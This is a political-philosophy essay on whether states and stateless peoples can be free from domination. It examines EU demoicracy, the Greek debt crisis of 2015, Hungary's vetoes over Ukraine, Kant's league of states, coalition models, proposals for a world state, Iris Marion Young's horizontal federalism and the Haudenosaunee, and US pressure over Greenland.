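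Suppose a minister from Lenna agrees to a fishing quota with other governments. The quota fails the first condition if she used the meeting to get something her own parliament had refused. It fails the second if Dorvany forced it on her. In *A European Association of Democratic States*, Bellamy calls this a two-level game, an idea he takes from the political scientist Robert Putnam. Each government has to reach agreement with the others as an equal and keep the agreement of its own citizens.

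Bellamy opposes a European government that answers directly to voters. In *An ever closer union among the peoples of Europe* (2013), he argues that majority rule is fair only among people who have a roughly equal stake in the decisions and enough common sympathy to see themselves as one public. He cites research finding that fewer than 15 per cent of EU citizens consistently called themselves Europeans, while about 40 per cent gave a purely national identity. *A European republic of sovereign states* (2016) also rejects proposals, such as Bohman's, to disperse sovereignty among many bodies, because no people could then control the result.

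He relies instead on devices the EU already has. One is the rule that every member must consent to a new treaty, through its parliament or a referendum. In June 2008, 53 per cent of Irish voters rejected the Lisbon Treaty, which changed how the Union makes decisions. The treaty couldn't take effect without Ireland, so the other governments promised that every state would keep its own member of the European Commission, which proposes laws. They also gave assurances about Irish neutrality, taxes and abortion law. In October 2009, 67 per cent voted yes. Ireland, with less than 1 per cent of the Union's people, had won a concession that applied to every member, though critics complained that the Irish had to vote until they gave the right answer.

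Most ordinary laws need the votes of 15 governments that together represent 65 per cent of the EU's population. The four largest states have well over half of that population but still need eleven others to pass a law, and the other 23 need some of the four. Bellamy says that in practice governments look for a consensus first.

National parliaments are supposed to keep ministers answerable at home. If parliaments holding a third of the votes allotted to them object that a proposal should be left to the states, the Commission must reconsider it. If those objecting hold more than half the votes and the Commission persists, governments or the European Parliament can stop the proposal early. In the ten years after the Lisbon Treaty took effect, parliaments reached the lower threshold three times and never reached the higher one, so this device has been fairly weak. Bellamy and Sandra Kröger would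 also let a third of the members in a quarter of the national parliaments propose laws.

A member can also leave, as Britain did in 2020. Bellamy values this right but thinks Britain used it badly, because other states and organisations will now shape its choices without giving it a vote. Norway, which never joined, adopts many EU laws to trade freely with the Union.

### Governing together, but not as one

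Bellamy's union is a version of "demoicracy", an idea that the political scientist Kalypso Nicolaïdis has done most to develop. Nicolaïdis (2013) defines it in *The Idea of European Demoicracy* as a union of peoples who "govern together but not as one".

A demoicracy requires its members to open their societies to one another, whereas an alliance mostly leaves those societies alone. A Greek can take a job in Germany, for example, and goods made to Greek standards can usually be sold there. A federal state also requires this openness, but its citizens form a single people, whose majority can overrule the parts. A demoicracy has no such majority, and its peoples lend powers to common institutions for particular purposes. They can in theory take those powers back, and they may leave.

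Nicolaïdis expects a demoicracy to suffer from "soft domination". Large states may push small ones around, or the central institutions may push all of them around. She asks what to do if curbing one kind of domination requires some of the other. This question arose in practice in 2007, when the EU's Court of Justice ruled against Swedish unions that had blockaded a Latvian company's building site to make the company sign a Swedish wage agreement. Bellamy objects that the court overrode a balance between workers and employers that Swedes had reached through their own politics. Latvians could reply that the unions were keeping them out of a market Sweden had agreed to open.

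If the court bases a ruling on the treaties, only a treaty change can reverse it, and that takes every member's consent. The veto that protects states from new treaties therefore also makes it hard for them to overrule the court. Bellamy adopts a proposal by the German political scientist Fritz Scharpf to let a large majority of governments override a ruling. Nicolaïdis draws on lawyers who prefer to leave open whether European or national courts have the last word. Bellamy's solution gives elected governments more control, but they might vote to overturn a ruling that a small state had won against a large one.

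### Greece in 2015

From 2010 Greece borrowed from other euro countries and the IMF on condition that it cut spending. In January 2015 Greeks elected a government under Alexis Tsipras that had promised to end the cuts. Talks with the lenders failed, and at the end of June he called a referendum on their latest terms.

Greeks were already withdrawing their savings, and the banks survived on emergency loans from Greece's central bank. The European Central Bank (ECB), which manages the euro, can limit such loans by a two-thirds majority of its governing council. On 28 June it refused to raise the limit from about €89 billion. The government closed the banks the next day and let people withdraw only €60 a day from cash machines. On 5 July, 61 per cent of voters rejected the lenders' terms. Eight days later Tsipras accepted a new programme on terms that were harsher in several respects. It was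 worth up to €86 billion, almost half of what Greece produced in a year. The ECB raised the limit on 16 July, the day after the Greek parliament passed the first measures.

A veto protects a state only to the extent that the state can manage without a decision. A larger share of Greeks than Irish voted no, yet the Irish won concessions and the Greeks got worse terms. Ireland could manage without the Lisbon Treaty, which the other governments wanted but couldn't bring into force unless Ireland ratified it. Greece could also refuse any agreement, but its banks couldn't reopen without one.

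The other euro governments dominated Greece because they were almost its only possible lenders and had wide discretion over the terms. Its main alternative was to leave the euro, which the treaties don't provide for and which would have destroyed much of the value of people's savings. Germany's finance ministry circulated a proposal for Greece to leave for at least five years. Bellamy counts the right to leave as a protection, but Greece's creditors could use leaving as a threat.

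Contesting the terms was also difficult, because finance ministers negotiated them in the Eurogroup, an informal body. In 2020 the Court of Justice ruled that savers who had lost money in Cyprus's 2013 rescue couldn't sue the Eurogroup for damages. The July agreement required Greece to clear relevant draft laws with the lenders' officials before showing them to the public or to parliament. In Lenna, an official checks bills for Dorvany's likely reaction out of caution, but the Greek government had to promise in writing to do something similar.

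The ECB is harder to judge. Its rules allow emergency lending only to solvent banks with enough collateral, and the Greek banks depended heavily on a state that was about to miss a payment to the IMF. But the rules gave the ECB some discretion over how much to allow and when, and no parliament could overrule it. The ECB may have acted in good faith, but republicans don't accept that as protection against an institution with the power to close a country's banks in the week before a vote.

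The governments weren't equals either. The fund that lent the money normally needs every member's agreement, but in an emergency 85 per cent of the votes is enough, and votes depend on how much capital each state has put in. Germany, France and Italy each hold more than 15 per cent, so each keeps its veto in an emergency, while smaller members lose theirs.

Two years earlier, Bellamy had written that the euro's new budget rules let creditor states dominate debtors. He thinks the currency may have gone further than an association of separate peoples could justify. His remedy is to make the banks a common responsibility and give control of budgets back to the states. A state that borrowed too much would then restructure its debts, and a European monetary fund, overseen by members of national parliaments, would make emergency loans. This addresses the right problem, because the creditors would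 have had much less power over Greece if it could have defaulted without losing its banks.

### The creditors' claim

The lenders had voters too. The German parliament voted by 439 to 119 to open talks on the new programme, and Germany's constitutional court has insisted that parliament keep control of the budget. Slovakia, where pensions were lower than in Greece, also shared the risk. If a Greek referendum could have obliged Slovaks to lend on terms that Greeks chose, Greeks would have controlled part of Slovakia's budget.

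The creditor peoples could therefore decide whether to lend, and could ask for reasonable assurance of repayment. But this doesn't explain why the agreement covered Sunday shopping, the ownership of pharmacies, and the rules for selling milk and bread. Bellamy also suggests that the crisis might have justified quite generous temporary transfers to keep every member able to govern itself, in which case the creditors' freedom to refuse was limited too.

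Greeks re-elected Tsipras that September, after he had accepted the programme. The vote gave him a mandate to carry it out, but it is weak evidence of free consent because no party likely to govern could offer an alternative. Similarly, the sick woman in Lovett's example has a reason to accept a job under an abusive boss, but the boss still has power over her after she accepts.

### One government's veto

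Greece needed a decision, but a government content without one can gain a lot from a veto. The EU still requires unanimity on foreign policy, tax and the admission of new members. According to the Latvian news site bb.lv (2025), Michal Ovádek of University College London counted 46 vetoes since 2011. Hungary had cast 19 of them, and Poland came next with seven. The Armenian site mitk.am (2026) reports that by April 2026 Hungary had cast 21 of 48.

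Many of Hungary's vetoes concerned Ukraine. In December 2025 the other governments found two ways around them. They agreed to borrow €90 billion for Ukraine under a procedure that lets some members go ahead without the rest, in this case without Hungary, Slovakia and the Czech Republic. They also used an article intended for economic emergencies to keep Russian assets frozen by majority vote. Until then, the freeze had depended on sanctions that every member had to agree to renew.

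The borrowing plan fits Bellamy's theory well, because he wants states to be able to opt out of common policies. The plan let Hungary keep its money and the others act. The other manoeuvre is more worrying, because if a majority can choose a legal basis that removes the veto whenever it is inconvenient, small states have a veto only with the majority's permission. Their protection then depends on a court being willing to strike down such choices. Daniel Hegedüs of the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, told Euronews that the strategy was not bulletproof, legally or politically.

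It did not fully work either. In March 2026 Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, blocked the loan during a dispute over a pipeline that brings Russian oil to Hungary. He lost the April election to Péter Magyar. The new foreign minister, Anita Orbán, said that Hungary had used its veto for "political theatre" instead of as a last resort, according to Mediafax's *Noul șef al diplomației maghiare*.

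Hungary's new government has continued to use its veto, though more selectively. In June it let the first block of Ukraine's membership talks open after winning recognition of its concerns about the Hungarian minority in Ukraine (Jarábik, 2026, *Friends on Ukraine's Terms?*). In September it refused to open another block (Euronews, 2026, *Another Hungarian veto slows Ukraine's EU accession process*). In October Ukraine changed its rules on minority languages. Hungary then unblocked half of the remaining talks but kept the last two blocks shut (Zoria, 2026, *Ukraine's last two EU negotiation blocks stay shut*).

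Hungary's demand isn't unreasonable in itself, because the EU requires candidates to protect minorities. The problem is that one interested government decides whether Ukraine has done enough, and can ask for more each time Ukraine gives way. Ukraine has no right to join, so Hungary could say it is merely declining to make an offer. But the EU tells candidates they will advance on merit, so a delay for any other reason looks more like a penalty. The veto also affects Moldova. Hungary was willing to let Moldova proceed, but *Ungaria pune din nou frână Ucrainei în drumul spre UE* reports that several members didn't want to separate the two candidates.

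Governments could keep unanimity for the final decision to admit a country and open each block of talks by majority vote. Hungary could still veto a country's admission, but it could no longer demand concessions in return for opening each of the six blocks. For ordinary laws, Bellamy would extend majority voting and let outvoted states opt out, unless a majority found that this would harm the others. Both reforms would be hard to adopt because every member state would have to agree to them.

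### What the protections depend on

A veto applies only to common decisions, so if Lenna and Dorvany both belonged to the EU, Lenna's veto wouldn't stop Dorvany from deciding on its own to cut off Lenna's gas. EU trade law would be more useful, because it forbids members to block exports to one another without a good reason, and Lenna's gas company could ask a judge in Dorvany to enforce it. If the judge ruled for the company, Dorvany's government would have to defy its own courts to ignore the ruling. The United States didn't have to defy its own courts when it ignored the International Court of Justice's ruling on Nicaragua.

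Courts protect small states less well when large ones can change the rules. In 2003 France and Germany broke the limit on budget deficits, and the other finance ministers suspended the procedure against them. The Court of Justice annulled that decision in 2004, but governments relaxed the rules the next year. Greece had no such influence over the terms of its loans.

Members also restrain themselves because they need one another. A government that bullies a neighbour today may want its vote next month, and leaving the Union would be costly. In 2011, according to figures Bellamy cites, every member except Britain, which has since left, traded more with the rest of the EU than with the outside world. But this restraint requires mutual dependence. Greece needed the other euro countries much more than they needed Greece, and its legal equality as a member did little to make up for that.

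The EU's voting rules would therefore be easy to copy but would probably achieve little by themselves. In a region where one state dominates the economy and its government obeys no court, a veto would let weak states refuse new common rules, but the dominant state could still cut off their trade or credit. Nicolaïdis is wary of offering the EU as a model for the world, partly because Europe once imposed its own standards of civilisation on others. She also points out that Europe's states learned to restrain their nationalism under the "security umbrella" of a hegemon, the United States. American protection made it easier for France, Germany and their smaller neighbours to treat one another as equals, but none of them controlled whether it would continue.

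## Can states be free with no government above them?

A citizen of Lenna can call the police if a neighbour threatens her, but if Dorvany threatens Lenna, Lenna can call on nobody with the power to stop it. International law applies to both countries, but the Nicaragua case showed that a powerful state can lose in court and carry on as before. Republicans usually think that citizens are free because the law protects them even from people who wish them well. It isn't obvious that a state could ever be free in this sense.

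Pettit's 2026 paper supports two different answers. He writes that without laws domination "will be rife", however kind the powerful may be, and compares laws to antibodies, which make a person immune just by being in the blood. But he also says that while law is essential for defining people's basic liberties, it isn't always necessary for defending them, because social norms or the prospect of losing esteem may hold the powerful back. No weak state is free today if freedom requires an enforcer, but some might be if other restraints can be enough.

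### Kant's league

Immanuel Kant published *Perpetual Peace* in 1795, the year his country, Prussia, joined Russia and Austria in dividing what was left of Poland. Two years later, in *The Metaphysics of Morals*, he argued that individuals need a state, for a reason close to the republican complaint about the kind master. Even well-meaning people can't be secure without common laws, he argues, because each of them will do what seems right to him, whatever the others think. They must therefore accept enforceable laws, and may compel their neighbours to do the same.

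Kant thinks states live in the same lawless condition as individuals without a government. He says reason requires states to accept public coercive laws, as individuals must, and to form a state of peoples that would eventually include the whole earth. But he recommends a league that has no power to compel its members.

Kant gives several reasons for proposing a league of states rather than a world republic. States don't want a world republic, so a league is the best available substitute. Each state also already has its own legal order, which people in a state of nature lack, so outsiders have no right to force it into a wider one. And he feared that if one power absorbed the rest, its laws would weaken as its territory grew, until it became a "soulless despotism" and then fell into anarchy.

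A republic already has its own legal order, which is a good reason not to force it into a world state, but that doesn't make it any safer outside one. The fear of despotism concerns an empire that absorbs its neighbours, and it's less clear that it applies to a federation that states join freely.

Wood (2015), in *Republican International Relations*, argues that weak states would be unfree even in a league that included every state and whose members all respected one another's freedom. Because members may leave at will and may not coerce one another, only a strong member's domestic politics keeps it from mistreating its weak neighbours. They are in the position of a slave with a kind master. Ukraine relied on such promises in 1994, when it agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory and Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect its borders. Nobody had a duty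 to enforce the promises, and Russia seized Crimea twenty years later.

Wood concedes that states in a league would have more to lose by interfering with each other, perhaps in prestige. His argument applies only to leagues that forbid all coercion between members. If members could agree to close their markets to a state that interfered with another, they could make interference expensive without a government above them.

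### Restraint without a ruler

Daniel Deudney's *Bounding Power* (2007) argues that anarchy among independent states and hierarchy under one ruler are both dangerous because they leave somebody's violent power unrestrained, whether that of other states or that of the ruler. Between these extremes he describes a "negarchy", an order whose members bind one another and any central authority they create, so that none of them can dominate.

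His main example is the American union between 1787 and 1861. Its member states gave up separate foreign policies and didn't arm against each other as European states did. But they kept their own militias, and the federal army had only about 16,000 men in 1860, so the federal government could not easily have conquered them.

Deudney thinks the amount of restraint people need depends on how easily they can destroy one another. Distance once let continents do without a common authority. Now that missiles can reach every country, he wants states to bind one another through strict control of nuclear weapons. He thinks they could do this without creating a world state.

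The American example shows that such an order can last for more than seventy years, but this one ended in a war that killed over 600,000 people. The southern states could fight that war because they had kept the means to resist the federal government, and they fought it to preserve slavery. For nearly four million enslaved people, the limits on federal power had mainly protected their masters.

### Six states and their alliances

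Pettit's law of peoples relies partly on weaker states combining against stronger ones. How far this can work depends on how power is distributed, as a simple model can show. Suppose state A has a power of 10, five other states have 3 each, and the side with the larger total wins any conflict.

A can overpower any one of the others. Together the five have 15, enough to check A. Four would still be enough, with 12, but three would not, with only 9. A therefore needs to detach just two members to break the alliance, perhaps by offering them cheap gas, and each member knows the others could be detached this way.

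If A's power is 30, all five together have half as much and will lose a fight against it. They may still have some protection, because they can weaken A even if they lose. If A would lose a third of its strength beating them, it won't fight them over a radio licence. But if A's power is 300, it can beat them with few losses, and the alliance hardly protects them.

The alliance also creates a danger for its own members. In the earlier case where A's power is 10, A and four of the others have a combined power of 22 and can crush the fifth, which has 3. The four could do it without A, and so could any two of them.

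### Does a possible coalition dominate anyone?

The same problem arises among citizens. Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, imagines a slave with three masters. No master acting alone is strong enough to interfere with him, but any two together are. All three are kind and have no thought of acting together. Simpson holds that the slave is still unfree, because only the masters' goodwill restrains them and he would be wise to stay on good terms with all three.

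Simpson gives a more realistic example, in which a Dalit, a member of the group at the bottom of India's caste system, draws water from a village well. Upper-caste villagers once lynched Dalits for this, but in the example every villager has come to reject caste, and the man draws his water without worrying about his safety. Only the villagers' moral convictions have changed, and republicans say a master's good intentions can't make his slave free. By that reasoning the Dalit is still unfree, but so is everyone else, because any group of people could overpower any one person, including a king or a general, if they chose to.

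Republicans rely on a possible group themselves, so they can't simply reply that such groups don't count. On Pettit's account, citizens keep their government in check partly because they could resist it together, though none could do so alone. Simpson argues that if citizens have this power before they organise, they also have the power to turn on any individual, and if they don't, nothing restrains the government.

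In *Preserving Republican Freedom*, Lovett and Pettit (2019) answer that a group has power only if it is equipped to act. Suppose a woman runs through a park every evening, and two people who live nearby would each like to attack her but need an accomplice. They can't do it unless each knows what the other wants and they share some idea of when and where to strike. In a healthy society, neither would dare to ask the other. Lovett and Pettit contrast this with a black customer entering a café in the American South in the early twentieth century. All the white customers know that if one of them orders him out, the rest will back that person up. They already dominate him, because they could throw him out whenever they wished.

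In his 2026 paper, Pettit adds a distinction between groups that make plans and groups that only carry out plans they already have. A town council can work out a response to almost any danger, while the lifesavers it hires have a few set routines, such as what to do when a current drags a swimmer out to sea. Pettit thinks citizens controlling a government are like the lifesavers, because they have established ways to vote, sue and protest, but none to persecute one person. Kolodny objects that the people could stop restraining the government and let it persecute someone. Pettit replies that having a joint plan for doing something doesn't give people a joint plan for stopping. Drivers avoid collisions by all following the rules of the road, but that doesn't enable them to agree to break the rules together.

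This is a good answer about millions of strangers, but a much less reassuring one about six governments. Each government can make its own plans, and they can sound one another out through ambassadors and regular summits. Lovett and Pettit concede that a handful of masters might find it very easy to join forces. They say the slave would then have good reason to fear that the masters will form a group that dominates him, but that they don't dominate him yet.

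Poland's history shows how little this distinction can matter in practice. In 1772 three rival powers, Russia, Prussia and Austria, agreed to take nearly a third of its territory, and by 1795 they had taken the rest. Russia could already dominate Poland by itself. On Lovett and Pettit's account, the three powers jointly dominated Poland only once they were in a position to act together, and before that Poland was only at risk of joint domination. Either way, a Polish minister would have needed to watch all three courts.

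The distinction between making and taking plans is more useful as advice on designing alliances. If Lenna and its neighbours agree only to close their markets to Dorvany when it cuts off someone's gas, they are like lifesavers with one routine. If they set up a council that can take any measure against anyone, it could act against a member, as the euro governments did against Greece. The narrow pact is safer for its members but useless against kinds of pressure that nobody foresaw. It may also not stay narrow. The American convention of 1787 met to revise the existing articles of union and wrote a new constitution instead.

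### Is the complaint about power or rank?

In *The Pecking Order* (2023), Kolodny argues that republicans have misunderstood what is wrong with slavery. He thinks the basic complaint is about being someone's inferior, not about being exposed to someone's will. On this view, a difference in power is much less objectionable if it is brief, easy to escape or confined to a small part of life. Kolodny also criticizes republicans for worrying about what might happen in imaginary circumstances when they should be looking at how people actually stand towards one another.

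Pettit replies that the accusation confuses two kinds of possibility. Dorvany, with its pipeline as it is now, can cut off Lenna's gas tomorrow. Another neighbour, which has no hold over Lenna today, might one day dam a river that Lenna needs. Lenna should worry about the dam only so far as it is likely, but it can complain about the pipeline however friendly Dorvany is.

Pettit adds that Kolodny's view makes the remedy too easy. As Pettit reads Kolodny, a powerful person makes someone inferior only if the powerful person uses or welcomes the power, or if the weaker person submits to it. Torvald, the husband in *A Doll's House*, could then solve Nora's problem just by regretting his power and never using it. Nora could also solve it herself by defying him, and might be to blame if she didn't. By the same reasoning, Lenna could free itself by no longer caring what Dorvany thinks.

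The reply about possibility succeeds, but Kolodny's idea explains something that counting power does not. The five small states in the model would probably resent A much more than they resent each other, even though any two of them could crush a third, because none of the five stands above the others. Rank also mattered a great deal to colonised peoples, whose rulers often treated them as members of inferior races.

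However, Kolodny's idea about inferiority can't replace the republican complaint about domination between states. He holds that only individual human beings can be one another's inferiors, so a state as such can't complain of being made inferior. And if five equals divide up a state, it loses its freedom whether or not any of them looks down on it.

### A state above the states

Wood concludes that republicans must work towards a global state. He considers making states equally powerful instead, and discusses the Scottish writer Andrew Fletcher's suggestion that countries build forts in mountain passes, because a fort can't invade anybody. Wood answers that modern armies also need aircraft and tanks, and that a country safe behind its forts could send these abroad more freely. Research on defending computer networks also helps people attack them. Even an impregnable country could suffer from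 economic pressure. Splitting up the largest states to equalise power would dominate the people who live in them.

Wood's global state would be much more limited than Martí's world republic. It would enforce equal sovereign liberties, tax members to keep any country from becoming destitute, and leave most other matters to its members. He suggests that NATO members could begin by placing their forces under a common command. Their smaller neighbours would then join for protection, followed by those countries' own neighbours.

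Countries just outside this growing union would have no say in the decisions of a very powerful neighbor. Wood admits that domination might increase for a time, but expects this to pass as long as any country can join. Yet a country that joins because it fears the union is close to being coerced. Wood also doubts whether superpowers would join, which is a serious gap in a plan to restrain them.

In *A Leap into Darkness*, Smith (2013) considers Kant's league, Rawls's society of peoples, a world state and networks of smaller institutions. He concludes that each either fails to end domination or can't be reached without damaging the just relations that citizens of legitimate states already have. Reformers may therefore have to do wrong and hope that success will justify it. Republicans have particular reason to be wary, because the people wronged would have no control over the reformers.

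The oldest objection to a world state is that it would be a master nobody could resist. Wood replies that its members would watch over it through courts, the press and public protest. But a government that commands all the world's armed forces can ignore a protest. Pettit thinks citizens need to be ready to resist their own government, and the same should apply to a global one.

The model of six states shows when small states can avoid being dominated by either a powerful state or a world government. Suppose A has a power of 10, the other five have 3 each, and all six set up a world government with its own separate forces worth 14. It can restrain A, even if A finds one ally. If it becomes oppressive, the five small states can muster 15 against it without A's help, though all five would have to act and their margin would be very small.

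Now suppose A's power is 30. A world government needs more than that to restrain A, and the small states, with 15, can resist the government only if A takes their side, so the government now dominates them in place of A. A world government is therefore safest where power is already spread widely enough for alliances to work, and most dangerous where one state's lead makes people want it. The model leaves out divisions inside the government, such as independent courts or soldiers from many countries who might refuse to fire on their own people. These could help a lot, as they do within states, but somebody would have to set them up before the government became strong enough to prevent it.

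### Freedom in some matters and not others

Pettit holds that freedom requires enough protection to remove good reasons for fear. Simpson's argument would rule out non-domination among states only if freedom required complete protection from every group that might form. Protection comes in degrees, and a state is freer the more others would lose, and the less they could gain, by interfering with it.

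A harder question is whether a state can be free in some areas and not in others. After 1945 Finland, which bordered the Soviet Union and had lost two wars to it, kept its parliament and market economy and ran its own schools. But in 1958 the Soviet government, which disliked a new Finnish cabinet, withdrew its ambassador and held up trade, and the cabinet resigned within months. In 1974 a Finnish publisher turned down Alexander Solzhenitsyn's *The Gulag Archipelago*, about the Soviet prison camps, and the Finnish translation appeared in Sweden.

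Finland was unfree in its schools as well as its foreign policy, even though Moscow seems not to have cared about Finnish schools. If Moscow could hold up trade over a cabinet at little loss to itself, it could have done the same over a school law. Its indifference didn't make Finland free in this area, just as a master's indifference doesn't make a slave free. An area is protected only if a stronger state can't easily use its hold over something else to get its way there.

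Treaties, courts and alliances can sometimes create such barriers. If Lenna has a second source of gas, belongs to a pact that would close seven markets to Dorvany, and can sue in Dorvany's own courts, Dorvany can no longer easily stop it from licensing a radio station. Dorvany could still invade, but a threat to do so over a radio licence would be hard to believe. Lenna would remain much less free on matters Dorvany might fight over, such as whether to host missiles belonging to a rival of Dorvany.

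## What is owed to peoples without a state?

Finland at least had a government that others recognised. In 1923 Deskaheh, a Cayuga chief, travelled to Geneva on a passport issued by the Haudenosaunee (Iroquois) Confederacy to ask the League of Nations to protect his people's self-government against Canada. The League never heard his case. In 1924 the Canadian government replaced the traditional council at Grand River, in Ontario, with an elected one of its own design.

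Pettit's theory has trouble with Deskaheh's complaint. Pettit defines a people by the state that rules it, so he concludes that there can be no people without a state. By this definition, the Haudenosaunee of Grand River belong to the Canadian people. They can object as citizens if a permanent majority rules them at will, but they have no separate claim to govern themselves.

He softens this by allowing that a state may be as rudimentary as a "tribal authority", which would give the Grand River council a people of its own. But he also takes a state to claim a monopoly of force in its territory, and Canada makes that claim over the same land, so his concession suits a tribe outside any state better than one inside Canada. *The Domination of States* argues that peoples under dictators keep a claim because they could in principle take over their state. That argument doesn't help the Haudenosaunee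 much either, since they could never take over Canada.

### Governing oneself among neighbours

The American political theorist Iris Marion Young argued that peoples without a state have a claim of their own, which she developed in the essay "Two Concepts of Self-Determination" and the book *Global Challenges*. *Self-determination as non-domination* (Young, 2005) starts from the apparent paradox that almost no Indigenous people believes it has full self-determination, yet almost none wants a separate sovereign state. Most don't think control over schools and religion is enough, because they also want to decide what happens to their land.

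On the usual view, a people is self-determining if it has a sphere in which outsiders have no authority. Young objects that this assumes peoples live apart, when most live side by side or intermingled. A strong people can dominate a weak one without interfering in its internal affairs, by setting the conditions under which the weak one has to act. The usual view also bars outsiders from intervening when a group's leaders dominate its members.

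Suppose 30,000 people called the Sarrin live in scattered villages in Lenna's hills, with Lennan towns in between. Lenna gives each village council full authority within the village and never overrules one. Then it dams the river upstream, and the villages lose their water even though the councils have kept all their powers.

Young keeps a presumption that outsiders should leave a self-governing people alone, but she adds duties for both the people and outsiders. Anyone harmed by a people's actions may demand negotiations, so a Lennan town could demand them from the Sarrin over the felling of a forest that protects the town from floods. Peoples who share a problem need a joint body in which they have equal status. That body may override a people to stop it from dominating another people, or to stop some of that people's members from dominating the rest, but the people being overridden must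 have a part in the decision.

Richer peoples must also help to pay for the governments of poorer ones. If self-government means not being dominated by neighbouring peoples, a people that can't afford clinics or lawyers doesn't have it yet. Some citizens of settler states call it contradictory to demand both self-government and a subsidy for it. They would be right if self-government meant having nothing to do with neighbouring peoples.

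Young calls her arrangement horizontal federalism. Most federations consist of large blocks of territory that have the same powers and deal with each other through a centre. In hers, units could have different powers and make agreements with each other directly, and a people could consist of separate villages or neighbourhoods. The centre would handle the constitution, currency, commerce and the environment, and perhaps little else.

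She applied the idea to Israelis and Palestinians. She supported a Palestinian state as a necessary step, but doubted that sovereignty would secure its water or help the Palestinian citizens of Israel. A single secular state would give everyone equal rights but would not recognize either group as a people. She instead imagined a federation of many Jewish and Palestinian units, which she described as an ideal rather than a peace plan. It would require extensive cooperation between peoples who have little reason to trust each other.

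### The Haudenosaunee example

Young found a precedent in the Haudenosaunee confederacy, the subject of her essay "Hybrid Democracy". The Mohawk, Oneida, Onondaga, Cayuga and Seneca formed it before Europeans settled near them, though estimates of the date differ by centuries. The Tuscarora joined in 1722. Each nation ran its own affairs and sent chiefs to a Grand Council that handled shared ones. Senior women of the clans chose the chiefs and could remove them. The Onondaga had fourteen of the fifty seats and the Seneca only eight, but the council decided by consensus, so the Onondaga couldn't use their extra seats to outvote anyone.

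Historians disagree about whether the Haudenosaunee confederacy influenced the American constitution. In 1744 Canassatego, an Onondaga speaker, advised the British colonies to unite as his people had, and Benjamin Franklin cited the confederacy in 1751 when he argued for a colonial union. Critics such as the anthropologist Elisabeth Tooker found little evidence that the framers of 1787 copied it. Young was more interested in showing that colonists and Native peoples had shaped one another's politics. The evidence for direct borrowing looks thin, but the confederacy can be a good model even if the framers didn't copy it.

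How the confederacy worked matters more for her purpose. Much of the written evidence about the council's rules comes from the nineteenth century or later, and some historians think the early league kept the peace among its members without governing them much. The confederacy protected its members from one another but was dangerous to outsiders. Haudenosaunee warriors broke up the Huron confederacy in 1649, and in 1742 Canassatego ordered the Delaware off disputed land in Pennsylvania, telling them they were a conquered people.

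The Haudenosaunee describe their relations with Europeans through a wampum belt whose two purple rows stand for two vessels travelling side by side, with neither crew trying to steer the other's vessel. (Historians dispute the authenticity of a 1613 treaty often linked to the belt.) The image expresses friendship, but it is also rather close to the non-interference that Young rejected.

### Who has the last word?

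The political theorist Jacob Levy thinks weak peoples need more non-interference than Young offers them. Levy (2008), in *Self-determination, Non-domination, and Federalism*, objects that non-domination is a standard for judging decisions, not for settling who may make them. Neer (2009), in *Institutional Political Responsibility in a Complex Environment*, explains that Levy fears that if peoples have to negotiate over who holds a right, the stronger one will use its strength to get it. He would let a weak people decide certain matters alone, while other peoples could only try to persuade it. Its authority could cover few matters and still be strong over those, so Young was wrong to treat non-interference as all or nothing.

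Levy is right that somebody has to hold the authority before negotiations start, but non-domination can help to decide who. If Lenna can live without a mine and the Sarrin can't live beside one, giving Lenna the final say puts the Sarrin at its mercy, while giving the Sarrin the final say costs Lenna some revenue. The test of any joint body is what happens when talks fail. The company has to offer the Sarrin something they want only if the mine can't go ahead without an agreement; otherwise, it only has to attend the meetings.

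Governments and Indigenous peoples disagree about what the principle of free, prior and informed consent requires. In 2007 the UN General Assembly adopted the Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples by 144 votes to 4. Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States voted against it, though all four later endorsed it. Under the declaration, states are to consult Indigenous peoples in good faith "in order to obtain" their consent before approving projects that affect their land. Many governments think this only requires them to seek consent, but many Indigenous peoples think it gives them the right to refuse a project.

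Courts have mostly taken a middle position. In 2004 Canada's Supreme Court held that governments must consult Indigenous peoples about land they claim, but that the claimants have no veto. In 2014 it recognised the Tsilhqot'in people's title to an area of British Columbia, and ruled that on such land a government needs consent or a compelling public reason to proceed without it. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights went further in 2007, requiring Suriname to obtain the Saramaka people's consent for large projects with a major impact on their territory.

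A ruling can also come too late. In 2021 Norway's Supreme Court held that the licences for wind farms at Fosen were invalid because the turbines violated the right of Sámi reindeer herders to their own culture. The turbines were already running by then, and they were still running when the herders accepted settlements in 2023 and 2024.

The right to refuse helped an Indigenous people in India stop a mine. *The role of political ontology for Indigenous self-determination* (Kramm, 2021) describes a dispute over a hill in the state of Odisha. The Dongria Kondh hold that their god Niyamraja lives there, while the company Vedanta regarded the hill as a deposit of bauxite, or aluminium ore. In 2013 India's Supreme Court left it to village assemblies to decide whether mining would violate their religious and cultural rights. The state government, which supported the mine, chose twelve villages out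 of more than a hundred. All twelve rejected the mine, and the central government refused permission for it.

Kramm argues that peoples can't determine themselves if negotiations start from the settlers' idea of what exists, in which a god's home is a replaceable resource. He wants federal institutions to make room for both the settlers' idea and the people's own. That would be valuable, but the right to refuse works without it, since neither the judges nor Vedanta needed to believe in Niyamraja.

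### Greenland between two powers

Greenland has about 57,000 people, most of them Inuit. Denmark ended Greenland's colonial status in 1953 by making it part of the kingdom, without holding a referendum there. Greenland gained home rule in 1979 and wider self-government in 2009, under an act that recognises Greenlanders as a people with the right to self-determination. Independence requires a referendum in Greenland and the consent of the Danish parliament. Denmark keeps control of defence and foreign policy, and its annual grant covers about half of the Greenlandic government's budget.

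In January 2025 Donald Trump, who had proposed buying Greenland in 2019, refused to rule out military or economic pressure to get it. A poll that month found that 85 per cent of Greenlanders didn't want to join the United States. In January 2026, two weeks after American forces captured Maduro, Trump threatened to impose tariffs on Denmark and seven other European countries until they agreed to a sale. On 21 January he ruled out force, announced the "framework" of a deal with Mark Rutte, the head of NATO, and dropped the tariffs. Greenland's prime minister, Jens-Frederik Nielsen, replied that only Greenland and Denmark could make agreements about Greenland. American, Danish and Greenlandic officials then began talks.

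Pettit can condemn the threats as an attempt to dominate Denmark. His definition is harder to apply when the seller is willing. In 1917 Denmark sold its Caribbean islands to the United States for $25 million, and during the same negotiations the United States accepted Danish control over all of Greenland. Danes had voted on the sale in a referendum, but the islanders had no official vote. If the islanders were simply part of the Danish people, then a state answerable to its people made the treaty. Pettit could object that the islanders had no equal share in control of Denmark. But if they had voted along with everyone else and lost, Young could still say that one people had disposed of another.

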